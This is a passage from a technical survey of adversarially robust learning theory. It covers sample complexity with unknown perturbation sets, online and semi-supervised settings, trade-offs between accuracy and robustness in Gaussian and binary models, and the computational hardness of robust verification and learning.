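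In the realizable setting, every class with finite d is learnable with respect to an ordered family. The learner finds the largest radius at which some member of H has zero robust training error. This radius is at least the true one, because some member of H is robust at the true radius. Robustness at the larger radius implies robustness at the true one. Lechner and colleagues' bound on the number of examples is about d·2^d/ε, and it relies on the compression argument from 2019.

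In the agnostic setting, this strategy and every other can fail. Suppose the inputs 0, with label −, and 2, with label +, are equally likely, and the radius is either 0.5 or 2. At radius 0.5, a threshold at 1 has robust risk 0. At radius 2, each ball contains the other input, so the same threshold fails on both inputs and has robust risk 1, while a constant classifier has robust risk 1/2. Any classifier with robust risk below 1/2 at the small radius has robust risk 1 at the large one. The training data are identical at both radii, so the learner cannot determine which classifier to choose from any amount of data.

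Lechner and colleagues therefore add a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and an input, the oracle either returns a permitted perturbation that changes the classifier's output or certifies that none exists. In the example, a single query about the threshold at 1 would determine the radius. With the oracle, agnostic learning is possible for any class of finite d and any ordered family, using about d·2^d/ε² examples and a number of queries at most quadratic in the sample size. The learner uses the queries to find the largest subset of its sample that some member of H classifies robustly under the true U.

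Uncertainty about the shape of U is harder to handle. For example, if U is a ball of unknown radius in one of four norms, the possible sets form a union of four ordered families, one for each norm. For some unions of just two ordered families, every learner without an oracle fails, even in the realizable setting. With the oracle, realizable learning is possible for any finite union.

For some families, the learner fails even with the oracle. Let the inputs be −3, with label −, and 3, with label +, and let H contain the thresholds. The adversary can move negative inputs by less than a and positive inputs by less than b, where a + b = 6 but the learner does not know a. The threshold at a − 3 is robust, and every other threshold has robust risk 1/2. The learner can narrow down a with finitely many queries but cannot determine it.

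Letting the classifier abstain solves this problem. Lechner and colleagues define a loss that penalizes abstaining on original inputs but not on altered ones. In the example, the learner trains one threshold as if only −3 could move and another as if only 3 could move. The combined classifier answers only where the two agree. It is right at both original inputs and abstains in between, so an adversary can make it abstain but can't make it answer wrongly.

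A similar rule works without knowledge of U. The learner answers at z only if all members of H with zero standard training error agree there. In the realizable setting, the robust classifier is one of those members, so any answer the learner gives on a perturbation of x is correct. The learner can still err by abstaining on an unaltered input. Lechner and colleagues bound this risk with the disagreement coefficient θ, which measures the size of the region where classifiers close to the best one can disagree, relative to their distance from it. About θ²(d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough.

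Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2021 that if the learner cannot abstain, U is unrestricted, and the attack oracle is the only source of information about U, the Littlestone dimension determines which classes are learnable. This dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force when examples arrive one at a time and some member of H is always right. It can be infinite even when d = 1, as it is for thresholds on a line, because the adversary can keep asking about the middle of the interval that contains the remaining cutoffs and reject every answer. Montasser showed in 2026 that bagging reduces the number of oracle queries from exponential in d and d* to polynomial, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

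### When inputs arrive one at a time

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) drops the assumption that original inputs come from a distribution. In each round, the adversary shows a perturbed input z, the learner predicts a label, and the adversary then reveals the true label and an original input x such that z is in U(x). In the realizable version, some member of H must be robustly correct on every revealed example.

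The smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee equals the depth of the deepest tree that meets two conditions. Each node must hold two inputs with opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets, and for every path from the root to a leaf, some member of H must be robustly right on all the examples chosen along it. At each node, an adversary can show the learner a point in the overlap and then reveal whichever input makes the prediction wrong. To match this bound, the learner compares possible original inputs in pairs, as in the global one-inclusion graph, and favors the label that would leave the deeper tree. Each mistake then reduces the depth by at least one.

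When U(x) = {x}, this depth is the ordinary Littlestone dimension. Thresholds on a line remain unlearnable in this online setting even with a margin. At any radius r, the adversary can show the middle point z of the remaining interval and then reveal either z + r with label + or z − r with label −. Whichever it reveals, some of the remaining thresholds are robust on that input, so the adversary can force a mistake in every round. The same class has d = 1 and is easy to learn when inputs are drawn from a distribution.

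If no member of H is always robust, Ashkezari compares the learner's mistakes with the total robust loss of the best member. Over T rounds, with tree depth L, the smallest achievable excess is between order √(TL) and order √(TL log T). If the learner knows only that U is one of k candidates, it can keep its mistakes to at most (L + 1) log₂ k in the realizable setting, where L is the depth for the true U. It runs one predictor for each candidate, follows the majority, and discards predictors that err, restoring them all when none remain. With L = 5 and k = 1,000, the bound is about 60 mistakes.

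### When unlabeled data are plentiful

For the touching balls, the learner doesn't know which inputs occur, but it can find out from unlabeled data. Every a_j has label + and every b_j has label −, so seeing either one determines the label at c_j. With 1,000 pairs, a sample of 5,000 unlabeled inputs misses about 0.7% of the pairs, and guessing on those gives a robust risk of about 0.3%. The learner needs no labels, which matches the class's full-set dimension of 0.

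Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability*, proved that this agreement holds generally. In the realizable setting, if a learner has about as many unlabeled inputs as a fully supervised learner would need labeled examples, the number of labels it needs is proportional to the full-set dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. Fewer labels can't be enough in general, because H may be able to label whole perturbation sets in every combination, and then knowing the inputs doesn't help to predict their labels.

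The learner first uses the labeled examples to find a classifier with low standard risk. In this step it can ignore the predictions of any classifier in H at inputs where that classifier is not robust, which reduces the effective dimension of the class from d to the full-set dimension. It then uses the classifier it found to label the unlabeled inputs, and runs an agnostic robust learner on them because such a learner tolerates the few wrong labels. In standard learning, unlabeled data give no comparable reduction in the number of labeled examples needed in the worst case, because the full-set dimension there equals d.

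## Calculations for particular data distributions

On a fixed distribution, robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning, even though both need about the same number in the worst case. If the distribution is fully specified, one can also calculate the lowest robust risk any classifier can reach, however much data it learns from.

### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt and colleagues studied a distribution in which each class is a round cloud of points. The labels + and − are equally likely, and an input with label y is

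x = yθ + σg

where θ is an unknown vector with p coordinates and g is a vector of independent standard normal noise. The vector θ has length √p, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The noise level σ can be as large as a constant times p^(1/4), so in high dimensions the noise in each coordinate can be much larger than the signal. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to r.

Combining p coordinates gives a lot of information about the label, even though each one gives little. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single training example (x₁, y₁) is enough for standard learning. With high probability, the linear classifier with weights w = y₁x₁ has a standard error of at most 1%.

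For robust learning, they used the average of y_i·x_i over n examples as the weights. For r up to 1/4, this classifier has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times r²√p. One example is still enough when r is below p^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.025 for p = 10,000. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better. If σ is proportional to p^(1/4) and n is below a constant times r²√p/log p, every learner has an average robust error of nearly 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

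A numerical case shows why averaging helps. Let p = 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1, and let σ = 4 and r = 0.5. By the worst-margin formula for linear classifiers, the adversary removes r‖w‖₁ from the margin. The mean margin is about 10,000 for any number of examples, because the noise in the weights is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it. The other quantities change:

| Examples averaged | Removed by the adversary | Mean worst margin | Standard deviation of margin | Robust error |
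|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,500 | −6,500 | 1,650 | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 12,000 | −2,000 | 1,200 | 95% |
| 4 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 890 | 12% |
| 16 | 5,800 | 4,200 | 570 | under 10^−12 |

With one example, the standard error is below one in a billion, since the mean margin is six standard deviations above zero. But each weight is ±1 plus noise with standard deviation 4, which raises its average absolute value from 1 to 3.3. The adversary can exploit every weight, including those that are mostly noise. Averaging 16 examples reduces the noise to 1 and the average absolute weight to 1.17. Even if the classifier used θ itself, the adversary would reduce its margin by 5,000.

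This calculation covers only averaging, and another learner may do better with the same data. For instance, a learner that kept only the signs of the largest 3% of the weights from one example, and set the rest to zero, would have a robust error of about 39% instead of over 99.99%.

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learner, including nonlinear ones. They draw θ at random from a standard normal distribution. Given the data, a new + input follows a Gaussian distribution centered at some vector m, and a new − input follows the same distribution centered at −m. If no coordinate of m exceeds r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every + input and add m to every − input. Both distributions are then centered at zero and identical, so any classifier is wrong half the time. With few examples, m is small because the data provide little information about θ. Each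 coordinate of m has a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)).

The logarithm weakens this bound in moderate dimensions, and the bound is almost uninformative for the numerical case above. It becomes strong in higher dimensions. With p = 1 million, r = 0.5 and σ = 20.7, one example gives a standard error of 1%, but with three examples every learner has an average robust error of at least 49.9%. With p = 100 million and σ = 65.6, one example again gives a standard error of 1%, but even with 25 examples every learner has an average robust error of at least 49.7%.

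The adversary in this proof makes the same change to every input of a class. The change works against every learner trained on those examples, so the adversary doesn't need to know the classifier. This matches the common observation that adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in another. The bound also applies to an adversary who cannot alter individual inputs but can shift the class centers between training and testing.

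*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds a similar contrast for linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the networks behind language models. Here they classify an input by using labeled examples in the prompt, and the adversary can cancel all but a constant part of the distance between the classes. One example in the prompt is enough to bring the standard error close to its minimum, but bringing the robust error close to its minimum takes about √p examples.

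The additional examples don't need labels. *Robust Alignment* (2026) shows that about √p unlabeled inputs can close the gap in the Gaussian model. In the numerical case, a classifier trained on one labeled example could label 15 more inputs almost without error. Averaging all 16 would then give the robust classifier in the last row of the table.

### Binary features

The number of extra examples needed for robust learning depends on details of the distribution that don't affect standard learning. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second model, in which every coordinate of x is 1 or −1. The jth coordinate equals yθ_j with probability 1/2 + τ, where θ is again an unknown vector of 1s and −1s. If τ is at least a constant times p^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a standard error of 1%.

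When p = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate agrees with yθ_j 60% of the time. The linear classifier built from one example has a mean margin of 400 with a standard deviation of 98, so its error on unperturbed inputs is about 0.002%. All its weights are ±1, so an adversary with r = 0.1 can reduce the margin by 1,000 and cause an error on almost every input. The classifier with weights θ has a mean margin of 2,000 and still classifies almost every input correctly under this attack. But for r above 0.2, the adversary can reduce any linear classifier's margin by more than its mean.

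Schmidt and colleagues proved that, whatever method is used to learn a linear classifier, its robust error stays near 1/2 until n reaches r²p/log p, up to constants. At radii proportional to τ, this threshold is about √p/log p, similar to the Gaussian case.

A simple nonlinear step makes the robust error equal the standard error. Before classifying, the program replaces each coordinate with 1 if it is at least 0 and with −1 otherwise. An adversary who can change each coordinate by less than 1 can't change any sign, so this step recovers the original input exactly. In the example, the robust error is then 0.002% for every r below 1, even with a single training example. No such step exists for the Gaussian model, because its lower bound also applies to nonlinear classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer helped on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or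 white, but not on CIFAR-10.

### Why this does not contradict the distribution-free bounds

Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast their distribution-free bound with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. The two are compatible because a distribution-free sample size must be enough for the worst distribution. Linear classifiers without an offset have VC dimension p, so when some linear classifier has zero robust risk, standard and robust learning both need on the order of p/ε examples. With p = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about a million examples, ignoring constants.

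The Gaussian model is far from the worst distribution for either task. Standard learning needs one example instead of a million because the two class centers are far apart relative to the noise in that direction. Robust learning needs on the order of r²√p examples, and √p is only 100. This is many times more than standard learning needs on this distribution, but still far below the distribution-free sample size. With one example, the distribution-free bound on robust risk exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing, which is consistent with every learner failing.

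Order p examples are enough to learn linear classifiers in the standard setting. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues asked whether they are also enough when there is an adversary at test time. They are, because the robust losses of linear classifiers have VC dimension at most p + 2. Schmidt and colleagues also asked whether, on some distribution, robustness could increase the number of examples needed by a factor of more than √p. For linear classifiers and a fixed target error, the distribution-free bound limits this factor to order p.

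### A distribution on which accuracy and robustness conflict

In the Gaussian example, the only obstacle is a shortage of data, because the classifier with weights θ has almost no robust error. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution on which more data cannot help. It has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, with probability 95%, and equals −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normal with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

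With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one is almost useless alone, but their average has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. An adversary with r = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, while hardly affecting the strong feature:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, r = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.9% | 0.1% |
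| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict applies to every classifier. A classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ whenever r is at least 2η. A standard accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

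The factor 19 arises because the adversary can make inputs from different classes look identical. If it reverses the weak features of a + input whose strong feature is +1, the altered input looks exactly like an unaltered − input whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier must treat the two alike. If the classifier predicts +, it is right on the altered + input and wrong on the unaltered − input. The strong feature is right 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time, a ratio of 19 to 1. Each percentage point of robust accuracy therefore lowers standard accuracy by at least 1/19 of a point.

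The result depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If it were always right, a classifier that used it alone would be both fully accurate and fully robust. The adversary must also be able to reverse the weak features, which takes only a tiny radius compared with the strong feature. If the strong feature is right with probability p₀, robust accuracy is at most δp₀/(1 − p₀).

The choice of training objective matters here even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues considered a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the classes with a margin, with η slightly larger and p₀ at most 97.5%. Minimizing the standard loss over the full distribution gives the classifier a standard accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1%. Minimizing the worst-case loss makes both accuracies equal to p₀ for every r below 1.

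### The lowest possible robust risk

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, no function has a robust risk below 5% at r = 0.06. A lower bound like this exists whenever the perturbation sets of opposite classes overlap on enough of the data, because no classifier can be robust on both a + input and a − input that share a perturbation. For example, if + and − inputs of equal probability can be paired so that every pair shares a perturbation, and the paired inputs make up 40% of the total probability, then every classifier has a robust risk of at least 20%.

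An adversarial Bayes classifier has the lowest possible robust risk, just as a Bayes classifier has the lowest possible standard risk. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, notes that finding the Bayes classifier is easy when the distribution is known, but finding the adversarial one generally isn't. The Bayes classifier picks the more likely label at each point, while the adversarial Bayes classifier's choice depends on all the inputs that an adversary could have moved to that point.

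One simple case has an exact answer. Let the inputs be numbers, with mean 2 for the + class and −2 for the − class, both normal with standard deviation 1 and equally likely. An adversary can move every + input left by r and every − input right by r. The classifier then faces two normal distributions with means 2 − r and r − 2, and no classifier can separate these better than a threshold at 0. That threshold also has no higher robust risk on the original data, because moving an input toward 0 is the adversary's best attack on it. The floor is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable falls below r − 2:

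| r | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest robust risk | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50% |

When r ≥ 2, the adversary can make the classes indistinguishable, and a constant classifier is optimal. If the two classes are more than 2r apart, the perturbation sets of points in different classes do not overlap, and the lowest achievable robust loss is 0.

Training programs usually minimize a convex loss in place of the robust loss. In standard learning, driving a typical convex loss to its minimum also drives the standard risk to its minimum. Meunier and colleagues showed that, with an adversary, no convex loss has this property for every distribution. Frank proved that, for distributions with a density, the property holds exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique, apart from differences that do not affect robust risk. In the example with means 2 and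 −2, the classifier is unique only for r below 2.

The failure at larger r can occur when the adversary can make the classes indistinguishable. A classifier whose score is 0 everywhere then minimizes the convex loss. Replacing 0 with tiny scores that alternate between positive and negative over very short intervals hardly changes the convex loss, but every perturbation set then contains points with both signs, so the robust risk rises from 50% to 100%.

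### More data can widen the gap between robust and standard classifiers

The best robust classifier can be inaccurate on unaltered inputs, so a learner that approaches it may lose standard accuracy. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) studied how much worse a robustly trained classifier performs than a normally trained one on unaltered test data. This gap is the difference between the two classifiers' standard losses, unlike the robust generalization gap.

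They used Gaussian classes with mean μ or −μ in every coordinate and a linear loss, −y(w·x), with each weight limited to the range from −1 to 1. For one coordinate, let u be the average of y_i·x_i over the training examples. Standard training sets the weight to 1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of u. Robust training minimizes r|w| − wu, so it does the same if |u| is greater than r and otherwise sets the weight to 0. Direct calculation with μ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 2 gives these gaps, on a scale where the lowest possible standard loss is −1:

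| Training examples | Gap at r = 0.5 | Gap at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The gap widens and then shrinks to zero when r is below μ, but widens with every additional example when r is above μ. In the second case, more data make it clearer that the adversary can reverse the feature, so robust training discards it more reliably, while standard training uses it more reliably. Chen and colleagues proved both patterns and similar ones for binary features. When |u| is below r, their published formula gives the weight the opposite sign to u rather than setting it to 0. This choice has a higher robust loss than 0 and doubles every gap without changing the pattern.

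In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied the standard loss of the robust classifier itself and found that, with a strong adversary, it eventually rises as data are added. They also derived a middle range of radii, just below μ, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again. That result uses the same formula for the weights, which fails to set the weight to 0 where it should. With this corrected, the loss falls steadily for every r below μ, so the middle range doesn't occur in the linear model. But in their simulations with the 0-or-1 loss and μ = 1, the error rose and then fell at radii from about 0.7 to 1.

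A linear loss approximates accuracy poorly because larger weights can lower it without limit. Min and colleagues therefore also built a model for the 0-1 loss. It has N columns, each with a + point at height h and a − point at height −h, where h is less than 1/4. A classifier sets a boundary at any height in each column and labels points above it +. Among boundaries with equal robust training error, the learner picks the one closest to height 0.

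Suppose r is between 2h and 1/2. If the learner has seen no examples from a column, its boundary there is at 0, and both points get the correct label. Once it sees the + point, it lowers the boundary to h − r to protect that point's whole perturbation set. The new boundary is below −h, so the − point now gets the label +. Every column that appears in the training data therefore adds one standard error. With N = 100, the expected risks are:

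| Training examples | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

The learner improves at its task of reducing robust risk, which falls from 100% to the minimum of 50%, but its standard risk rises from 0 to 50%. If r is below 2h, the standard risk stays at 0 regardless of the number of training examples. Min and colleagues call the model highly simplified and do not offer it as a description of real data.

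### A limit for every classifier on the hypercube

In high dimensions, even a small set of errors can be close to most inputs. Diochnos and colleagues proved this for uniformly random strings of p bits, using error-region risk, which compares h(z) with the true label of the perturbed input z. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of unperturbed inputs and p is large, an adversary who can flip about 1.17√p bits per input can raise its error to 50%, and one who can flip about 2.34√p can raise it to 99%. For any p, 1.52√p flips are enough to reach 50% and 3.04√p are enough to reach 99%.

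The proof treats the classifier's errors as a set of strings and bounds the number of other strings within r flips of that set. The worst case for the adversary is a Hamming ball, which contains every string within some number of flips of a center. An isoperimetric inequality due to Harper and Nigmatullin shows that a Hamming ball has the fewest strings nearby among all sets of its size. We can take the center to be the all-zeros string. The number of ones in a random string has mean p/2 and standard deviation √p/2, so a ball containing 1% of all strings consists of those with at most about p/2 − 1.17√p ones. Half of all strings have at most p/2 ones, and flipping 1.17√p bits takes any of them into the ball.

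The number of flips grows with p but shrinks as a share of the input. It is about 33 bits (4%) for p = 784 and 1,170 bits (0.12%) for p = 1 million. Lowering the standard error improves robustness only slowly. At p = 10,000, a classifier needs a standard error below about 0.003% to keep its error below 50% against 200 flips.

The bound does not hold for robust risk. Suppose 99% of strings have the label − and a classifier always predicts −. Its robust risk is 1% at every radius, because its prediction never changes. Its error-region risk is high, because an adversary can turn most strings into strings whose true label is +.

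### What these models imply about images

None of these distributions resembles that of photographs. The pixels of a photograph depend strongly on their neighbors, whereas the bits of a uniformly random string are independent. Diochnos and colleagues say that their bound, like others of its kind, does not cover distributions that generate images or speech. A bound that applies to every classifier also applies to people. Schmidt and colleagues raised this objection to a related bound by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, arguing that it does not account for the central fact that people still recognize adversarial images.

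The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues is less open to this objection because it distinguishes between learners with much information and learners with little. It proves that a classifier can be accurate and still vulnerable without any flaw in its design or training. But it does not predict how many photographs a network needs. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be much less noisy than their model assumes. Their bound also averages over all possible class centers θ, while a learner for photographs has to handle only the few that occur in practice. A network with suitable built-in assumptions about images could therefore need far fewer examples, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest adding more such assumptions.

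Tsipras and colleagues discuss the objection that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict for images, since people seem to have both. They reply that people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a model may still get much of its accuracy from such features and lose that accuracy when robust training makes them unusable.

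The distance between classes helps to decide which model is relevant. If images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, some function has zero standard risk and zero robust risk, so the data distribution cannot cause a conflict between the two like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed. The conflict could still come from too little data, from a class of networks that does not contain such a function, or from training that fails to find it. With more data, robust accuracy in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues keeps rising until it is close to standard accuracy. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, it stops at 95%, and any classifier with standard accuracy above 95% has robust accuracy below 95%.

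## Proofs about the computing cost of robustness

Finding a robust classifier may take too long even when one exists and the data are enough to identify it. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, in the worst case over distributions, robustness raises the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, but their bound doesn't count the running time of each call to RERM. Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input. Efficiency is a separate question for each of three tasks: computing the robust loss of a given classifier on one example, minimizing the robust training error over a class, and learning a robust classifier by any method.

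### Computing the robust loss at one input

For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ ball, the adversary can choose the worst change to each coordinate separately, so the worst-margin formula needs only one subtraction. In a neural network, the effects of different coordinates interact. A ReLU network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to replace each negative sum with 0, and passes the results on.

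Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input in a given range pushes a ReLU network's output into a given range. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for the question would also solve every problem in the large class NP, which most computer scientists think impossible. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the network can represent this clause as

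1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.

The inputs can also be fractions, however. If every x is 1/2, every clause looks true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues added units to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these units accept every input between 0 and 1. They repaired the proof and found a version with a single hidden layer. For a formula with v variables, the network computes

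f(x) = sum over variables of |x_i − 1/2| − sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − the clause's three terms)

where two ReLUs produce each absolute value. The first sum reaches its maximum, v/2, only if every x_i is 0 or 1. The second sum is 0 at such a point only if every clause is true. So f reaches v/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

This can be stated as a question about robust loss. Let x be the input whose coordinates are all 1/2, with label +, and let U(x) be the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around it, which consists of all points with coordinates between 0 and 1. Let h answer − where f is at least v/2 and + elsewhere. Since f is 0 at x, h is correct there, and its robust loss at x is 1 exactly when the formula has a solution. If each clause has three different variables and the formula has no solution, f never rises above v/2 − 1 in the ball, so the difficulty does not come from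 near ties.

Once we know which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds its maximum quickly. But 300 ReLUs can have as many as 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units. With few input coordinates, most combinations can't occur. One hidden layer of N ReLUs divides p-dimensional space into at most about N^p regions, which is a billion for N = 1,000 and p = 3 but 10^30 for p = 10. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if 3-SAT takes exponential time, no algorithm can in general do much better than checking the regions one by one. It also proves that even approximating a network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard.

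*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proved that hard cases remain even when the carefully chosen weights in such constructions vary a little. The proof starts from formulas with m clauses that either have a solution or leave at least 10% of the clauses false under every assignment. In the resulting network, the maximum output is at least m/60, or 0.017m, from the threshold, above or below it. Random noise with standard deviation 1/2,048 on every weight shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The noise therefore changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). An exact algorithm that was fast on average over this noise, for every starting network, would give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

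### Minimizing the robust training error

For linear classifiers RERM is efficient if some member of the class has zero robust training error. With ℓ∞ balls it is a linear program, which looks for weights w and bounds u that satisfy

y_i(w·x_i) − r(u₁ + … + u_p) ≥ 1 for every example, and −u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j for every coordinate

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extended this to any convex perturbation sets with an efficient separation test. Given a point z, the test either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane with z on one side and U(x) on the other. The algorithm uses the test to search for a perturbation z of some x_i that the current weights misclassify. Such a z violates the condition y_i(w·z) > 0, which every acceptable w must satisfy. The ellipsoid method uses each violated condition to shrink the region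 that can contain a solution, and needs only polynomially many steps. If U(x) is not convex, its convex hull can replace it, because a linear classifier that is right on all of U(x) is also right on the hull. An approximate separation test is also necessary, because any efficient method for computing the robust loss of linear classifiers can be used to build one.

For norm balls these algorithms also solve the learning problem, because RERM succeeds for linear classifiers once there are enough examples.

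For the next simplest class, classifiers that threshold a polynomial of degree 2, Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that robust learning under ℓ∞ perturbations is intractable, although standard learning is efficient. Even computing the robust loss is hard, because it requires checking whether the polynomial crosses the threshold anywhere in a box around the input. For example, the polynomial could be the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over the edges of a graph, where each node i has a coordinate x_i between 0 and 1. This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where it equals the number of edges that join a 0 to a 1. The maximum is therefore the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split in two, and finding it is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut.

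Label errors increase the computation needed to learn even linear classifiers. If each label flips independently with a fixed probability below 1/2, Montasser and colleagues still have an efficient algorithm for balls in any ℓp norm, though only at a radius slightly below r. In the agnostic setting, where the errors can follow any pattern, learning linear classifiers is intractable even without an adversary. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi therefore set a weaker goal in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020). For example, the robust risk at radius 0.9r may be up to 1.1 times the lowest robust risk at radius r, plus ε.

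Their learner uses an algorithm that updates its weights after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes on clean data, meaning examples that the best classifier gets right. The learner repeatedly picks a random training example that the current weights get wrong and passes it to this algorithm. Even the best classifier gets some of these examples wrong, and updating on them would push the weights in the wrong direction. But while the current error is more than 1.1 times the lowest possible, at least one in eleven of the examples that the weights get wrong is clean. A run that picks only clean examples brings the error down to at most 1.1 times the lowest possible within M updates. Such runs are rare, so the learner needs a number of runs exponential in M.

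With inputs scaled to have norm at most 1, M is of order 1/r² for ℓ2 balls and (log p)/r² for ℓ∞ balls. Apart from polynomial factors, the running time is 2 raised to a power of order 1/r² for ℓ2 balls, and p raised to a power of the same order for ℓ∞ balls. At r = 0.1 and p = 784, ignoring constants in the exponent, these are about 10^30 and 10^289. Assuming that approximating 3-SAT takes exponential time, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no proper learner can substantially improve the exponent for ℓ∞ balls when the allowed reduction in radius is small. An improper learner might be faster. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) leaves the running time of improper learning with a margin as an open problem.

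### Why no learner can be efficient on some tasks

A learner could avoid a hard minimization problem by using a different method or function class. To rule out every efficient method, Gourdeau and colleagues start from a class of functions on b-bit strings that no efficient algorithm can learn in the standard sense. They turn it into a task where standard learning is trivial and robust learning is as hard as learning the original class.

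The adversary can flip k bits of the input, for any chosen k ≥ 1. The new input contains 2k + 1 copies of each bit of x, followed by the correct label c(x) as a final bit. With k = 1, the string 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. Standard learning needs no data because a classifier can read the label from the last bit.

A robust classifier can't rely on that bit, but it can recover x by taking the majority in each block, then compute c(x). The adversary can't change any majority with k flips, so this classifier has zero robust risk. A learner that can search every candidate needs few examples to identify it. If the original class contains 2^100 functions, about 7,200 examples guarantee such a learner a robust risk of at most 1% with probability 95%.

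Now suppose that some efficient algorithm A learns the new task robustly. We could use it to learn the original class as follows:

1. Collect ordinary examples (x, c(x)) and convert each one to the new form. The labels are known, so this is easy.
2. Run A on them to get a classifier h.
3. To classify a new string x, repeat its bits as before, set the last bit to 0, and apply h.

In the third step we don't know c(x), but the string we build differs from the correct one in at most the last bit, so it belongs to the perturbation set and a robust h must label it c(x). This procedure would learn the original class efficiently, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works for both robust risk and error-region risk because the true label is constant within each ball.

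The robust loss is easy to compute in this task. With b = 100 and k = 1, an input has 301 bits and U(x) has 302 members, so it is enough to run the classifier on each member. Learning can therefore be intractable even when the robust loss can be computed efficiently.

### Statistical queries and cryptography

The idea of placing the label in a fragile part of the input comes from Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. They asked whether classifiers are vulnerable because no robust classifier exists, because learning one takes too much data or too much computation, or because nobody has found the right algorithm. They argued that a shortage of data is not the reason by proving that if a finite family contains a robust classifier for every distribution that might occur, RERM needs a number of examples proportional only to the logarithm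 of the family's size.

One proof that computation can be the obstacle to robustness uses two well-separated distributions, one for each class, hidden in a random low-dimensional subspace and surrounded by Gaussian noise. Many of the averages a learner might measure are the same for both classes. A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn a classifier that withstands large perturbations, but any statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn one that withstands even small perturbations. Statistical-query algorithms use approximate averages over the distribution, such as the average gradient of a loss, instead of individual examples. Gradient descent and most other standard methods work this way, though nearest-neighbor classification does not. Within this model, the proof needs no unproved assumption.

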